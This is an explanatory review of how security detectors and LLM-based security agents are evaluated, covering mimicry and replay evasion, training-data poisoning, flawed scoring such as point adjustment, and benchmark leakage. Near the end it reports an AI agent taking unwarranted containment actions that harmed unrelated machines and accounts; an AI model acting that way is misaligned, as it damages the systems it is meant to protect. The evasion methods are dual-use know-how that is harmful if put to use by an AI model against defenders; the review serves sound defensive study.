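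| Detector | Four 2018 DARPA recordings, before | After | Three OpTC attacks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| NodLink | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| ThreaTrace | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Magic | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The attack weakened three of the detectors much less on OpTC. Nasr and colleagues suggest that OpTC's richer text makes hiding harder and that the dataset offers fewer harmless items to imitate. Flash had detected little on OpTC even before the attack.

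They then took away the attacker's access, so the attacker did not know which detector was running and could not test against it. The attacker could copy only from items of the same kind with a suitable amount of activity. Averaged over six of the seven recordings (all but FiveDirections), recall still fell by 20 points for Flash and by 36 to 53 points for the others. Results were erratic, with the same attack cutting Flash's recall to zero on Trace but leaving it at 1.00 on Cadets.

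On Cadets, hiding the attack from ThreaTrace raised the detector's false-positive rate from 12% to 75%, because the copied activity made harmless items look strange. A security team would probably notice that something was wrong. The recall figures also depend on the older lists of malicious items. The list for Trace alone has 68,173 items, far more than a manual check found, so hiding most of them may not mean hiding the attack.

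### Testing a defence with somebody else's attack

Nasr and colleagues re-ran a robustness test that Flash's developers had published. The test adds connections from the malicious items to the same few harmless ones, but does not update the text that Flash reads. Before any attack, Flash's recall averaged 0.72 across eight datasets.

| Attack on Flash | Average recall | Average events added |
|---|---|---|
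| Flash's own test | 0.85 | 780,576 |
| The same, with the text updated | 0.43 | 3,409,971 |
| Nasr and colleagues, no access | 0.33 | 86,430 |
| Nasr and colleagues, full access | 0.08 | 134,247 |

In Flash's own test, recall rose because random connections made the malicious items easier to spot. An attacker would not keep using a disguise that attracts attention, so the 0.85 is not evidence of robustness.

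Some newer detectors come with similar evidence. *ProvAgent* (2026) runs Goyal and colleagues' released code on the Cadets recording and reports stable performance. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reproduces the same attack with 1,000 to 5,000 added events and reports a modest loss, although Goyal and colleagues needed at least 9,000 against the easiest to evade of the three detectors in the table. Goyal and colleagues designed their methods to exploit other detectors. Resistance to them is a reasonable first check, but it doesn't show what an attacker who had studied ProvAgent would do.

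The same problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted and circumvented seven. Those seven had interfered with the standard gradient-based attack without removing the errors it exploits, and attacks designed for each defence found those errors. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, written after a decade of such work, Rando, Zhang and colleagues still describe resistance to tiny changes in an image as largely unsolved and say that many evaluations lack rigour.

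Attackers can also evade hand-written rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of detection on individual computers, cites an analysis which found that small changes to a command can evade many public rules written in a widely shared format. The survey also distinguishes mimicry, in which attackers disguise their activity but leave the log accurate, from deleting or falsifying records. Most tests of provenance-based detectors assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the log, but an attacker who can may not need mimicry.

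### Altered attacks and new attacks

Some researchers use altered copies of known attacks in place of attacks that nobody has seen. Zaro set out to do this in a study from November 2026, but found that the two behaved quite differently and studied the difference instead.

Zaro's study uses the version of CIC-IDS-2017 that Liu's group corrected, with duplicate flows removed. Zaro trained four detectors and set each one's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on harmless validation traffic. In the first test, the attacker may alter 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of the packets that the attacking machine sends. At the largest budget for these changes that counts towards the robustness score, the attacker can roughly double a typical feature's value. In the second test, for each of six attack types, Zaro retrained the detectors without that type and measured their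 recall on it. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Detector | Recall, known attacks | Lowest recall, altered attacks | Recall, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer (a newer type of neural network) | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The boosted trees were as robust as the random forest but detected only about half as many of the attacks that were absent from their training data. Recalculating the dependent features to make the altered flows arithmetically consistent changed each detector's lowest recall by less than four points.

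Zaro could test the two tree-based detectors more conclusively than by trying many variants. For each flow in a sample, a solver searched the whole permitted range of changes and either found a variant that evaded the detector or proved that none existed. At the budget in the table, it proved for each detector that no variant of at least 99.8% of the flows could evade it. That share is the adaptive recall with no limit on queries, and it is exact for the permitted changes. The neural networks had no such guarantee. Their recall dropped to 18.7% and 66.7% under an attacker who saw only scores and could change a typical feature fivefold.

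The certificate's value then depends on which changes the permitted set excludes. Zaro's attacker cannot change the victim's replies, the protocol fields or the initial TCP window sizes, and Zaro suspects, but has not checked, that the trees rely on such features. Someone who controls the attacking machine can usually change its initial window size, and in USB-IDS-1 that feature alone almost separated attacks from normal traffic. The certificate may therefore not cover the changes that are easiest to make. The altered flows are also only lists of numbers, and satisfying eight identities does not guarantee that real packets could produce them.

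Results in the second test varied much more between attack types. Every detector caught all the unseen distributed denial-of-service flows, probably because ordinary denial-of-service attacks remained in the training data. The boosted trees caught 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of unseen password guessing. Results also varied by chance between runs, and the transformer caught 88.2% of the unseen botnet flows in one run but none in the other four. Each run had only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows, so the figures for those two types are unreliable, but the gap remained when Zaro left them out.

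On the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, the random forest detected 83.3% of attacks of unseen types, the boosted trees 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. Each model scored lower on these attacks than on altered ones. The same institute produced both datasets, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

Zaro recommends reporting both results separately, at a fixed false-positive rate. Even the average recall over unseen attack types overstates how well the detector would do against real attackers, because they choose which type to use. If two types would serve the same purpose, an attacker can use the one the detector misses, so recall on that type is what matters.

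### Poisoning the data for retraining

An attacker can evade a trained detector by changing the attack, or poison the detector by interfering with its training. Regular retraining gives attackers regular opportunities for poisoning, because some of the new examples come from them.

The simplest method is to get malicious files into the training data labelled as benign. The usual labelling rule would allow this for the Gigabud samples that no antivirus product flagged. A detector trained only on normal activity has the same weakness if an intruder was already active when its makers recorded that activity.

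Attackers can also exploit active learning, in which analysts label only the few items the detector is least certain about. Suppose a team labels 50 apps a month and 50 ordinary new apps fall in the uncertain range. If an attacker submits 450 harmless decoys that the detector is equally uncertain about, only about five of the 50 labels will go to ordinary apps, and the detector will become outdated almost as fast as if nobody were labelling anything. This is a hypothetical calculation, not an experimental result.

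### Do real attackers bother?

Much of the research above assumes a more capable attacker than most real ones. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for attackers who use the methods from the literature and found no evidence of any. They also obtained data from a security company whose deployed detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to examine. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been common knowledge for decades.

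This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that attackers aren't using sophisticated ones. The company's sample contained pages the detector was uncertain about, so the experts would never have seen a page it confidently passed as harmless. Public databases likewise record only the incidents that somebody noticed and explained. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this in their slides, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

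They also argue that defeating a model is different from defeating a company's defences. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, all of which combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers block attackers who send many attempts. The response is delayed and reflects the decisions of several layers, so an attacker cannot easily tell which attempt succeeded or why.

Network detectors are even harder to probe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot access a deployed model's gradients and that these systems are not designed to answer their queries. It considers simple, blind changes the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that detectors that keep changing are especially hard to evade, because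 what an attacker learned about an earlier model may no longer apply. Retraining provides this protection but also exposes the detector to poisoning.

Evasion is still not rare, because attackers can also search for it without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients, but assumes that an attacker without them could follow much the same procedure by picking changes at random and keeping the best. Blind mimicry hid many malicious items from Nasr and colleagues' four detectors. A detector that fails only against blind changes is in more danger than one that fails only against gradient attacks.

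The strongest practical obstacle may be noise. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, observe that a query which the system flags costs an attacker more than one that it passes, because it can lead to a slower service or a closed account. Existing attacks made many such queries. Redesigned versions made between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer, some of them at the price of far more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) replies that the few hundred that remain are plenty to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects to the other half of the bargain, since the quiet versions can need millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If n₁ queries raise a flag at cost c₁ each and n₂ do not, at cost c₂ each,

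total cost = c₁ × n₁ + c₂ × n₂.

If a flagged query costs 1 and an unflagged query costs 0.001, then 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones cost 1,100 in total, of which the unflagged queries account for 1,000.

An attacker's failed attempts are harder to notice when the detector already raises many false alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate, a million flows a day produce about 10,000 false alarms, and an attacker who failed 99 times before succeeding would add about 1% to that number. On a system that normally raises ten alarms a day, the same failures would be obvious. A low false-positive rate therefore protects against adaptation as well as saving analysts' time, unless the attacker can practise on a copy of the detector.

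Query counts also leave out the attacker's skill and time. In the contest described in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), participants had to alter phishing pages so that they evaded a detector but looked the same in a browser. Teams that used fewer queries ranked higher. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the team that used fewer queries took longer. The researchers also found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

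That omission matters more as adapting an attack to a detector takes less labour. The contest and the phishing data date from 2021 and 2022, when this work took an expert's time. If AI agents can now do some of it, attacks that were not worth the trouble then may be worth it now, and a defender who relies on attackers' reluctance would need newer measurements to justify doing so.

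## Are detectors for industrial plants tested any better?

Few attackers seem to take much trouble to evade detectors, but at least one who targeted an industrial plant did. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) cites Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and sent normal-looking false sensor readings to the monitoring system. Tests of plant detectors rarely include such an attacker. They also use a flawed scoring rule, under which random guessing beats published neural networks.

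### How a plant differs from an office

In a waterworks, power station or factory, sensors measure levels, pressures and flows. Small computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and switch pumps and valves. A central supervisory system, known as SCADA, collects the values and shows them to operators. Some detectors read the network packets sent between these machines, but most discussed here read the sensor values. They learn from normal operation to predict or reproduce the values, and raise an alarm when the error is large.

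Plants repeat the same cycles day after day, so normal behaviour is easier to learn than on an office network, which weakens Sommer and Paxson's objection to learning "normal". But plants are harder to defend in other ways. Equipment can stay in service for 30 years and often cannot run modern cryptography, so an intruder can forge commands and readings (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, 2023). According to *IPAL* (2021), attackers usually design an attack for one or a few sites, and it may consist of permitted commands sent at the wrong moment. Signatures of past attacks are of little help in detecting such attacks.

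Mistakes are also more serious. A missed attack can wreck machinery or make a tank overflow, and Lamberts and colleagues warn that automatically blocking suspicious traffic may do more harm than the suspected attack. Nobody can stage attacks on a working plant just to collect examples, and operators rarely share the data they have.

### Four recordings

Researchers therefore rely on small replicas and simulations. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) built SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant, and WADI, a scaled-down distribution network. HAI combines a boiler, a turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation. BATADAL is a simulation of a city's water network, made for a competition.

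| Dataset | Sensors and actuators | Normal operation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 7 days | 36 in 4 days |
| WADI | 123 | 14 days | 15 in 2 days |
| HAI | 86 | 4 separate recordings | 50 in 2 recordings |
| BATADAL | 43 | 365 simulated days | 14 |

*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a SWaT attack in which the attackers falsified a tank's level sensor and switched off a pump to make the tank overflow.

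Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 papers that proposed industrial detectors. Only a third used any public dataset, and the average paper tested on 1.3 datasets. The two most popular datasets, SWaT and a set of packets from a miniature gas pipeline, appeared in 20% of the papers.

SWaT's attackers never repeated an attack, so nobody can use the dataset to measure how reliably a detector catches any one kind. The labels also return to "normal" before the plant has recovered, so a correct report that the plant is still disturbed counts as a false alarm.

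Some sensors also drift. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) dropped SWaT's chemical sensors because their baselines moved by as much as 18 standard deviations between recordings. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) mentions a published detector that did poorly on one such sensor for the same reason. Turrin, Erba and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* (2020) that many detectors assume sensor values keep the same distribution. Some recall scores on industrial data are below 70%.

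BATADAL has a whole year of normal operation, but *DKD-KAN* (2026) rejected it because it is simulated, has only one reading an hour and is incompletely labelled. WADI and SWaT have one reading a second, so the 495,000 readings in the commonly used SWaT training file cover less than six days, and WADI's 784,537 readings cover about nine. Both are shorter than the recordings they came from. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists newer SWaT recordings, including two from early 2026, but *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, from September 2026, still used the one from December 2015.

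### Point adjustment

An attack on a plant lasts minutes or hours, and one alarm during that time may be enough for operators to act. Researchers therefore devised a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them. Each flagged reading outside an attack still counts as one false alarm.

Suppose a test has 10,000 readings, 1,000 of them during a single attack, and a detector ignores the data and flags 1% of readings at random. It will flag about ten readings during the attack and 90 outside it. The chance that it flags none of the attack readings is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so point adjustment almost always credits it with detecting the whole attack.

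| | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack readings counted as detected | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attack readings counted as missed | 990 | 0 |
| False positives | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 10% | 91.7% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 score | 0.02 | 0.96 |

With one reading a second, this random detector would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 864 a day. Its adjusted F1 score is most inflated when attacks are long. If the attack covered only 100 readings, the detector would hit it 63% of the time, and a hit would give it an adjusted F1 score of about 0.67.

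Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment on real benchmarks in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*. They compared seven published deep-learning detectors with three crude baselines. These were random scores, the size of the scaled sensor values used directly as the anomaly score, and an untrained neural network. The table gives F1 scores for the baselines and four of the detectors.

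| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| Size of the values | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| THOC | 0.880 | 0.612 | 0.506 | 0.130 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.570 |

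After adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on both datasets. Without adjustment, random scores do only as well as flagging every reading, which scores poorly because attacks make up just 12.3% of SWaT's test readings and 5.8% of WADI's. GDN was the only detector that clearly beat the crude baselines on both datasets without adjustment. The baselines do well because many attacks push a sensor to an unusually high value, which can be detected without machine learning.

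Kim and colleagues set each threshold using the test data, which favours every method. They also gave the two crude baselines a window of 120 readings, and window length affects the score. Neither point makes a ranking credible when random numbers come first.

The unadjusted SWaT scores have a different problem. One attack lasted ten hours and accounts for 36,000 of the test's roughly 55,500 attack readings. A detector that flagged that attack perfectly, missed the other 35 and raised no false alarms would have a recall of 0.65 and an F1 score of 0.79. Several methods in the table score almost exactly that. Their published scores don't show which attacks they caught, but a detector can miss nearly all the attacks in SWaT and still have an unadjusted F1 near 0.8.

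### From point adjustment to newer measures

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, had already criticised the data behind many such results. They found four faults in popular collections of recordings from web services, servers and spacecraft: anomalies that are trivial to find, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies that cluster towards the end of a recording. Their most cited evidence is that a single line of code solved 316 of the 367 series in a benchmark from Yahoo. They chose the constants in that line by brute force for each series, already knowing the answers, so the result shows how easy the series are but does not provide a usable detector. They did not examine SWaT or WADI, but SWaT has at least two of the same faults, since an eighth of its test readings are anomalous and Kim and colleagues found labelled attack periods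 that look like normal operation.

Wu and Keogh think a test series should ideally contain exactly one anomaly, which makes scoring simple. *PaAno* (2026) lists that restriction among the unrealistic assumptions of older benchmarks. For a plant, a single anomaly is more realistic than SWaT's 36 in four days, but a team would need many such series to learn anything.

Kim and colleagues proposed a compromise, PA%K, which credits a whole attack only if the detector flagged more than K% of it. In the worked example, the random detector flags about 1% of the attack, so it would get no extra credit at K = 20. *PaAno* dropped point adjustment and uses a cleaned benchmark, TSB-AD, with four measures that need no threshold. TSB-AD's main measure, VUS-PR, averages the area under the precision–recall curve over several tolerances for alarms slightly before or after an anomaly.

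In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random detectors can also score well on these replacements. Lyu used 250 series, each with one anomaly, and counted how often a random detector reached 90% of the best score from six real ones. Lyu then let the random detector try repeatedly and kept its best result, like a researcher who trains a model several times and reports the best run.

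| Measure | One try | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards alarms close in time to the anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC (as VUS-PR, but with the ROC curve) | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Running a random detector many times does little to raise its best VUS-PR score, because its precision stays near the base rate. Lyu found the same pattern on most other benchmarks, none of them industrial. He recommends that researchers use precision–recall measures and report how many runs they tried.

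Older habits continue alongside the new measures. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), a small detector for water plants, was trained on 30,000 SWaT rows, 45% of them attacks, and its researchers kept that proportion when they split the data. For WADI, the paper lists 162,824 attack rows and 109,092 benign ones. Kim and colleagues report about 10,000 attack readings and about 162,800 benign ones in the usual WADI test file, so the labels in the *Ti-iLSTM* paper may be swapped.

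Which method ranks best also depends on the measure. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports on a team in Aachen that compared ways of turning sensor values into categories. One method had the best accuracy, another the best recall, and a third did best on measures that combine timing with detection.

### Simple rules and lucky settings

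A plain range check does surprisingly well on these datasets. MinMax records each sensor's highest and lowest values during normal operation, widens that range slightly, and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, found that simple methods could match complex ones on four industrial datasets.

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) later tested how much detectors depend on their settings. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, they ran MinMax and three more elaborate detectors with up to 10,000 random combinations of settings on SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. On SWaT, MinMax had a median F1 score of 0.80 and a best of 0.82. TABOR, which combines a model of each sensor's timing with a probabilistic network and a range check, had a best of 0.79 but a median of 0.15. Reporting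 only the best results would make the two look similar. A plant operator, who has no recorded attacks to tune TABOR on, would probably get a score nearer 0.15.

When the researchers applied the ten best configurations from one dataset to another, the results were on average no better than with random settings, and 0.18 below the best possible.

MinMax's median scores of 0.80 on SWaT and 0.52 on WADI are also close to the 0.81 and 0.57 of GDN, the best deep detector in Kim and colleagues' comparison, though the two teams may have prepared the data differently. The ten-hour attack probably inflates MinMax's score too. That score fell abruptly when MinMax had much less training data, and Wolsing and colleagues suspect that it had stopped detecting that attack. Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Poster*, scored detectors on each attack separately and found that performance varied with the type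 of attack, which a single F1 score hides.

Detectors trained on labelled attacks face a harder problem. Wolsing and colleagues trained a random forest on the gas-pipeline packets, of which 22% are attacks. Its recall was 0.987 with about 48,000 attack packets in the training data, but only about 0.44 with 5,000, which is still more than any plant could supply. The forest needed only three examples to detect one attack, but that attack used a command code that never occurs in normal operation, so a hand-written rule would also catch it. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) took detectors with published detection rates above 99% and left whole attack types out of their training data. For some of those types, detection fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

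### Hiding an attack behind false readings

An attacker who can falsify readings can try to make a disturbed plant look healthy. In terms of the threat model, the main limit is which sensors the attacker controls. Erba and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder trained on normal sensor values, with attackers who alter readings on their way to the supervisory system. They tried three methods:

- replaying readings recorded on an earlier, normal day
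- passing readings through a neural network trained on normal data, without any knowledge of the detector
- searching for values that the detector accepts, with full access to it

The table gives the detector's recall when the attacker controls every sensor, and when the attacker controls only those attached to one controller.

| Attack | BATADAL, all sensors | BATADAL, one controller | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller |
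|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Neural network | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Search | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Replay needs no knowledge and no computing, and it hides almost everything if the attacker controls the whole plant. With partial control, replayed readings can contradict the genuine ones. In another test on BATADAL, replay made the detector catch more of the attack until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 values. The search method needed far less control. Altering four of WADI's 82 sensors cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

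Erba and Tippenhauer then tried cruder disguises on four other detectors from leading security conferences, and three of them failed. One detector, PASAD, monitored a single SWaT tank-level sensor, and its recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06 when the attacker reported the sensor's average value throughout the attack. A second detector learned rules that always hold in normal operation, for example that a tank's level rises after its inlet valve opens. On BATADAL its recall fell from 0.47 to 0.0005 when every sensor reported a constant value, which a human operator would probably notice. Many of the detector's rules apply only when something changes, so constant readings did not break them.

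Some of these starting scores were weak, partly because reproducing the detectors was difficult. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the rule-based detector from its paper and could not match its published results on SWaT or WADI. Wolsing and colleagues found that the detector's published recall on both datasets was well above the median they got with random settings, and concluded that its developers had probably tuned it.

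### Results from working plants

Few results from live plants are public. The tests of PASAD included data from a Swedish water distribution plant, and Erba and colleagues cite another detector whose developers used data from two water treatment plants. Recorded data from a real plant is a better test of false alarms than a replica, but it rarely contains attacks. Wolsing and colleagues cite trial deployments in which detectors were hard to configure and then performed worse than they had in the laboratory. They also note that ageing parts and gradual changes in operation show up only in a real deployment. Some of the private datasets that Lamberts and colleagues counted may come from working plants, but outsiders cannot check them.

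Erba and colleagues came closest to a public field trial, using the WADI replica itself. They trained the autoencoder on 15 hours of normal operation, then ran it on the live plant for another seven. It raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, a rate of about seven a day. They then staged five attacks, and it detected four. When they repeated the attacks with readings falsified in real time, it detected none.

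## Do tests of language-model defenders repeat these errors?

Security teams now use large language models to help work out what a detector's alarms mean. These programs, trained on vast amounts of text, can read a log entry, write a database query and explain a conclusion. They have usually had no labelled examples from the test network, so they have had less chance than nPrintML to learn that network's quirks. But their training text may include accounts of the test attacks, or even the answers. Many of the tests also contain few distinct attacks, and their attackers never respond to the defender.

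### Triage, hunting and response

Most of these systems are agents, so the model can run a search, look at the result and choose the next search. In triage, a detector has already raised an alert, and the agent either passes it to an analyst or closes it. In hunting, the agent searches raw logs for signs of an attack without an alert to start from. In incident response, the agent acts itself, for instance by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account.

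In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH to test how well agents triage alerts for a security operations centre (SOC). They replayed four days of logs from a staged company network through monitoring software, which raised alerts. They then gave each agent one alert at a time and tools for searching the surrounding logs. All the agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, but organised the investigation in five different ways. Every agent closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest method, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, did best.

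Agents often took an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One method closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches had found nothing, and 30.3% of the other attack alerts. Having the model review its own decision made results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one copy of the model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, and it missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

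*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can answer questions about eight staged attacks on a fictional company by querying 57 tables of logs. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), agents hunt through 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records for malicious events and submit their exact times. They are limited to 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services, replays past incidents in a controlled cloud environment. *OpenSec* (2026) covers agents that act on their conclusions.

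| Source | Agent's task | Test material | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | Close an alert or pass it on | 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack | F1 of 0.744 for the best standard method, 0.958 for AIDA |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer questions about an attack | 589 questions on eight attacks | Average reward of 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model |
| Chona and colleagues | Find malicious events without an alert | 26 simulated campaigns | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, flagged 3.8% of malicious events |
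| Begimher and colleagues | Investigate cloud incidents | 794 cases | 97.1% of real incidents detected, 73.4% of false alarms rejected |
| *OpenSec* | Contain an attack | 40 episodes for each model | GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of episodes |

Scores on ExCyTIn-Bench are easy to misread because wrong answers can earn partial credit. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong one earns 0.4 if it includes the last intermediate finding before the answer, another 0.16 for the finding before that, and so on. An average of 0.606 therefore means at most 60.6% of the answers were right.

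MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 46% on the hunting benchmark, against a pass mark of 50%, which is hard to reconcile with 3.8%. The 46% is probably the share of kinds of attacker activity for which the model found some trace. No model passed in either account. The benchmark comes from Simbian, a security company that may have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short.

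In *OpenSec*, GPT-5.2 identified the real threat when it acted, but it acted in all 40 episodes and had looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its actions. A score for finding the threat would have missed the harm done to machines and accounts unrelated to the attack.

Scores also depend on the whole set-up and not only on the model, since AIDA and the methods it outperformed all used GPT-4.1. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) covers 30 tasks and reports better results when models follow a fixed sequence of steps than when they reason freely. Anand (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five leading models on more than 50 scenarios and found that their errors changed with log format and prompt wording. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) covers 11 models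 and concludes that reasoning and reliability still need to improve. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, has agents write detection rules and run them on emulated attacks, so the agents' work is as easy to test as a conventional detector.

### Few attacks behind many test cases

ALERT-BENCH has 1,247 alerts but only one staged campaign. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 come from two rules about failed requests to a web server, and neither rule produced any benign alerts. A program that flagged every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would catch 220 attack alerts, miss five and raise no false alarms. Its F1 score would be 2 × 220 / (2 × 220 + 5), or 0.989, which is higher than AIDA's.

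That program would be useless on most real networks, where failed web requests are routine. The five weaker methods cannot have used this shortcut much, because they missed many of those alerts. AIDA may have gained a little from it, since its developers adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. But it also did well on a second recording, where the published rates imply it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. Both recordings come from the same collection of staged attacks.

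A count of alerts also doesn't show which attacks an agent missed. Almost all the attack alerts came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden pages and known weaknesses, and an analyst who sees a few of those knows about the scan. AIDA caught 217 of these 220 alerts. It missed all three alerts from a scan for other services and one of the two from the attacker's use of administrator rights, the stage a security team would most want to know about. These five alerts are too few to measure anything, as Tsegai and colleagues say.

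The base rate is also unrealistic. Nearly one in five alerts in the test is real, compared with about one in 10,000 at the large operations centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite. AIDA escalated about 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. At that rate, it would escalate about 117 false alarms in 10,000 alerts containing one real attack. The agent that Begimher and colleagues tested would escalate about 2,660, although the false alarms in their benchmark may be harder to dismiss than everyday ones. Their 794 cases derive from 129 incident patterns, and the published scores are for their own agent.

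All 7,542 questions that Wu and colleagues generated, including the 589 test questions, come from eight attacks. An agent that learns from the training questions therefore learns about the same attacks and log tables that appear in the test, much as randomly splitting a malware collection puts relatives of the test files in the training data. One method of learning from the training questions raised GPT-4o's average reward from 0.26 to 0.39, but the test doesn't show how much of that gain would carry over to another company's logs. The highest figure for GPT-4o, 0.563, comes from trying each question up to three times and keeping the best attempt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires knowing each attempt's score, which a security team would not know.

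GPT-4o scored 0.459 when it could search only the detector alerts, 0.213 with only the raw logs and 0.260 with both. It did best with the alerts alone because the questions derive from them. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on attacks that existing detectors miss.

The hunting benchmark takes its labels from Sigma rules, which are hand-written detection rules in a widely shared public format. A conventional tool running the same rules over the logs should find nearly every labelled event, and so come close to a perfect score on a test that five language models failed. The comparison is unfair to the models, because they presumably get no credit for finding a malicious event that no rule matches. The 3.8% figure measures how well they reproduced the rules' matches within a query limit, which is a narrower ability than hunting.

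### Answers in the training text

Evertz and colleagues classed data leakage as likely in many papers because the test data were public before the model was trained. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured how much such leakage could matter for an investigation benchmark. They used the first edition of Boss of the SOC, a contest that the software company Splunk made public in 2017. Its 31 scored questions are about an attack on a website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company.

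An agent normally answers by searching the company's logs. For 23 of the questions, it also receives the answers to the earlier questions they depend on. Kassianik and colleagues took away the logs and all other tools, first keeping those earlier answers and then removing them. The table gives the share of available points earned.

| Model | Logs, tools and earlier answers | Earlier answers only | Question only |
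|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% |

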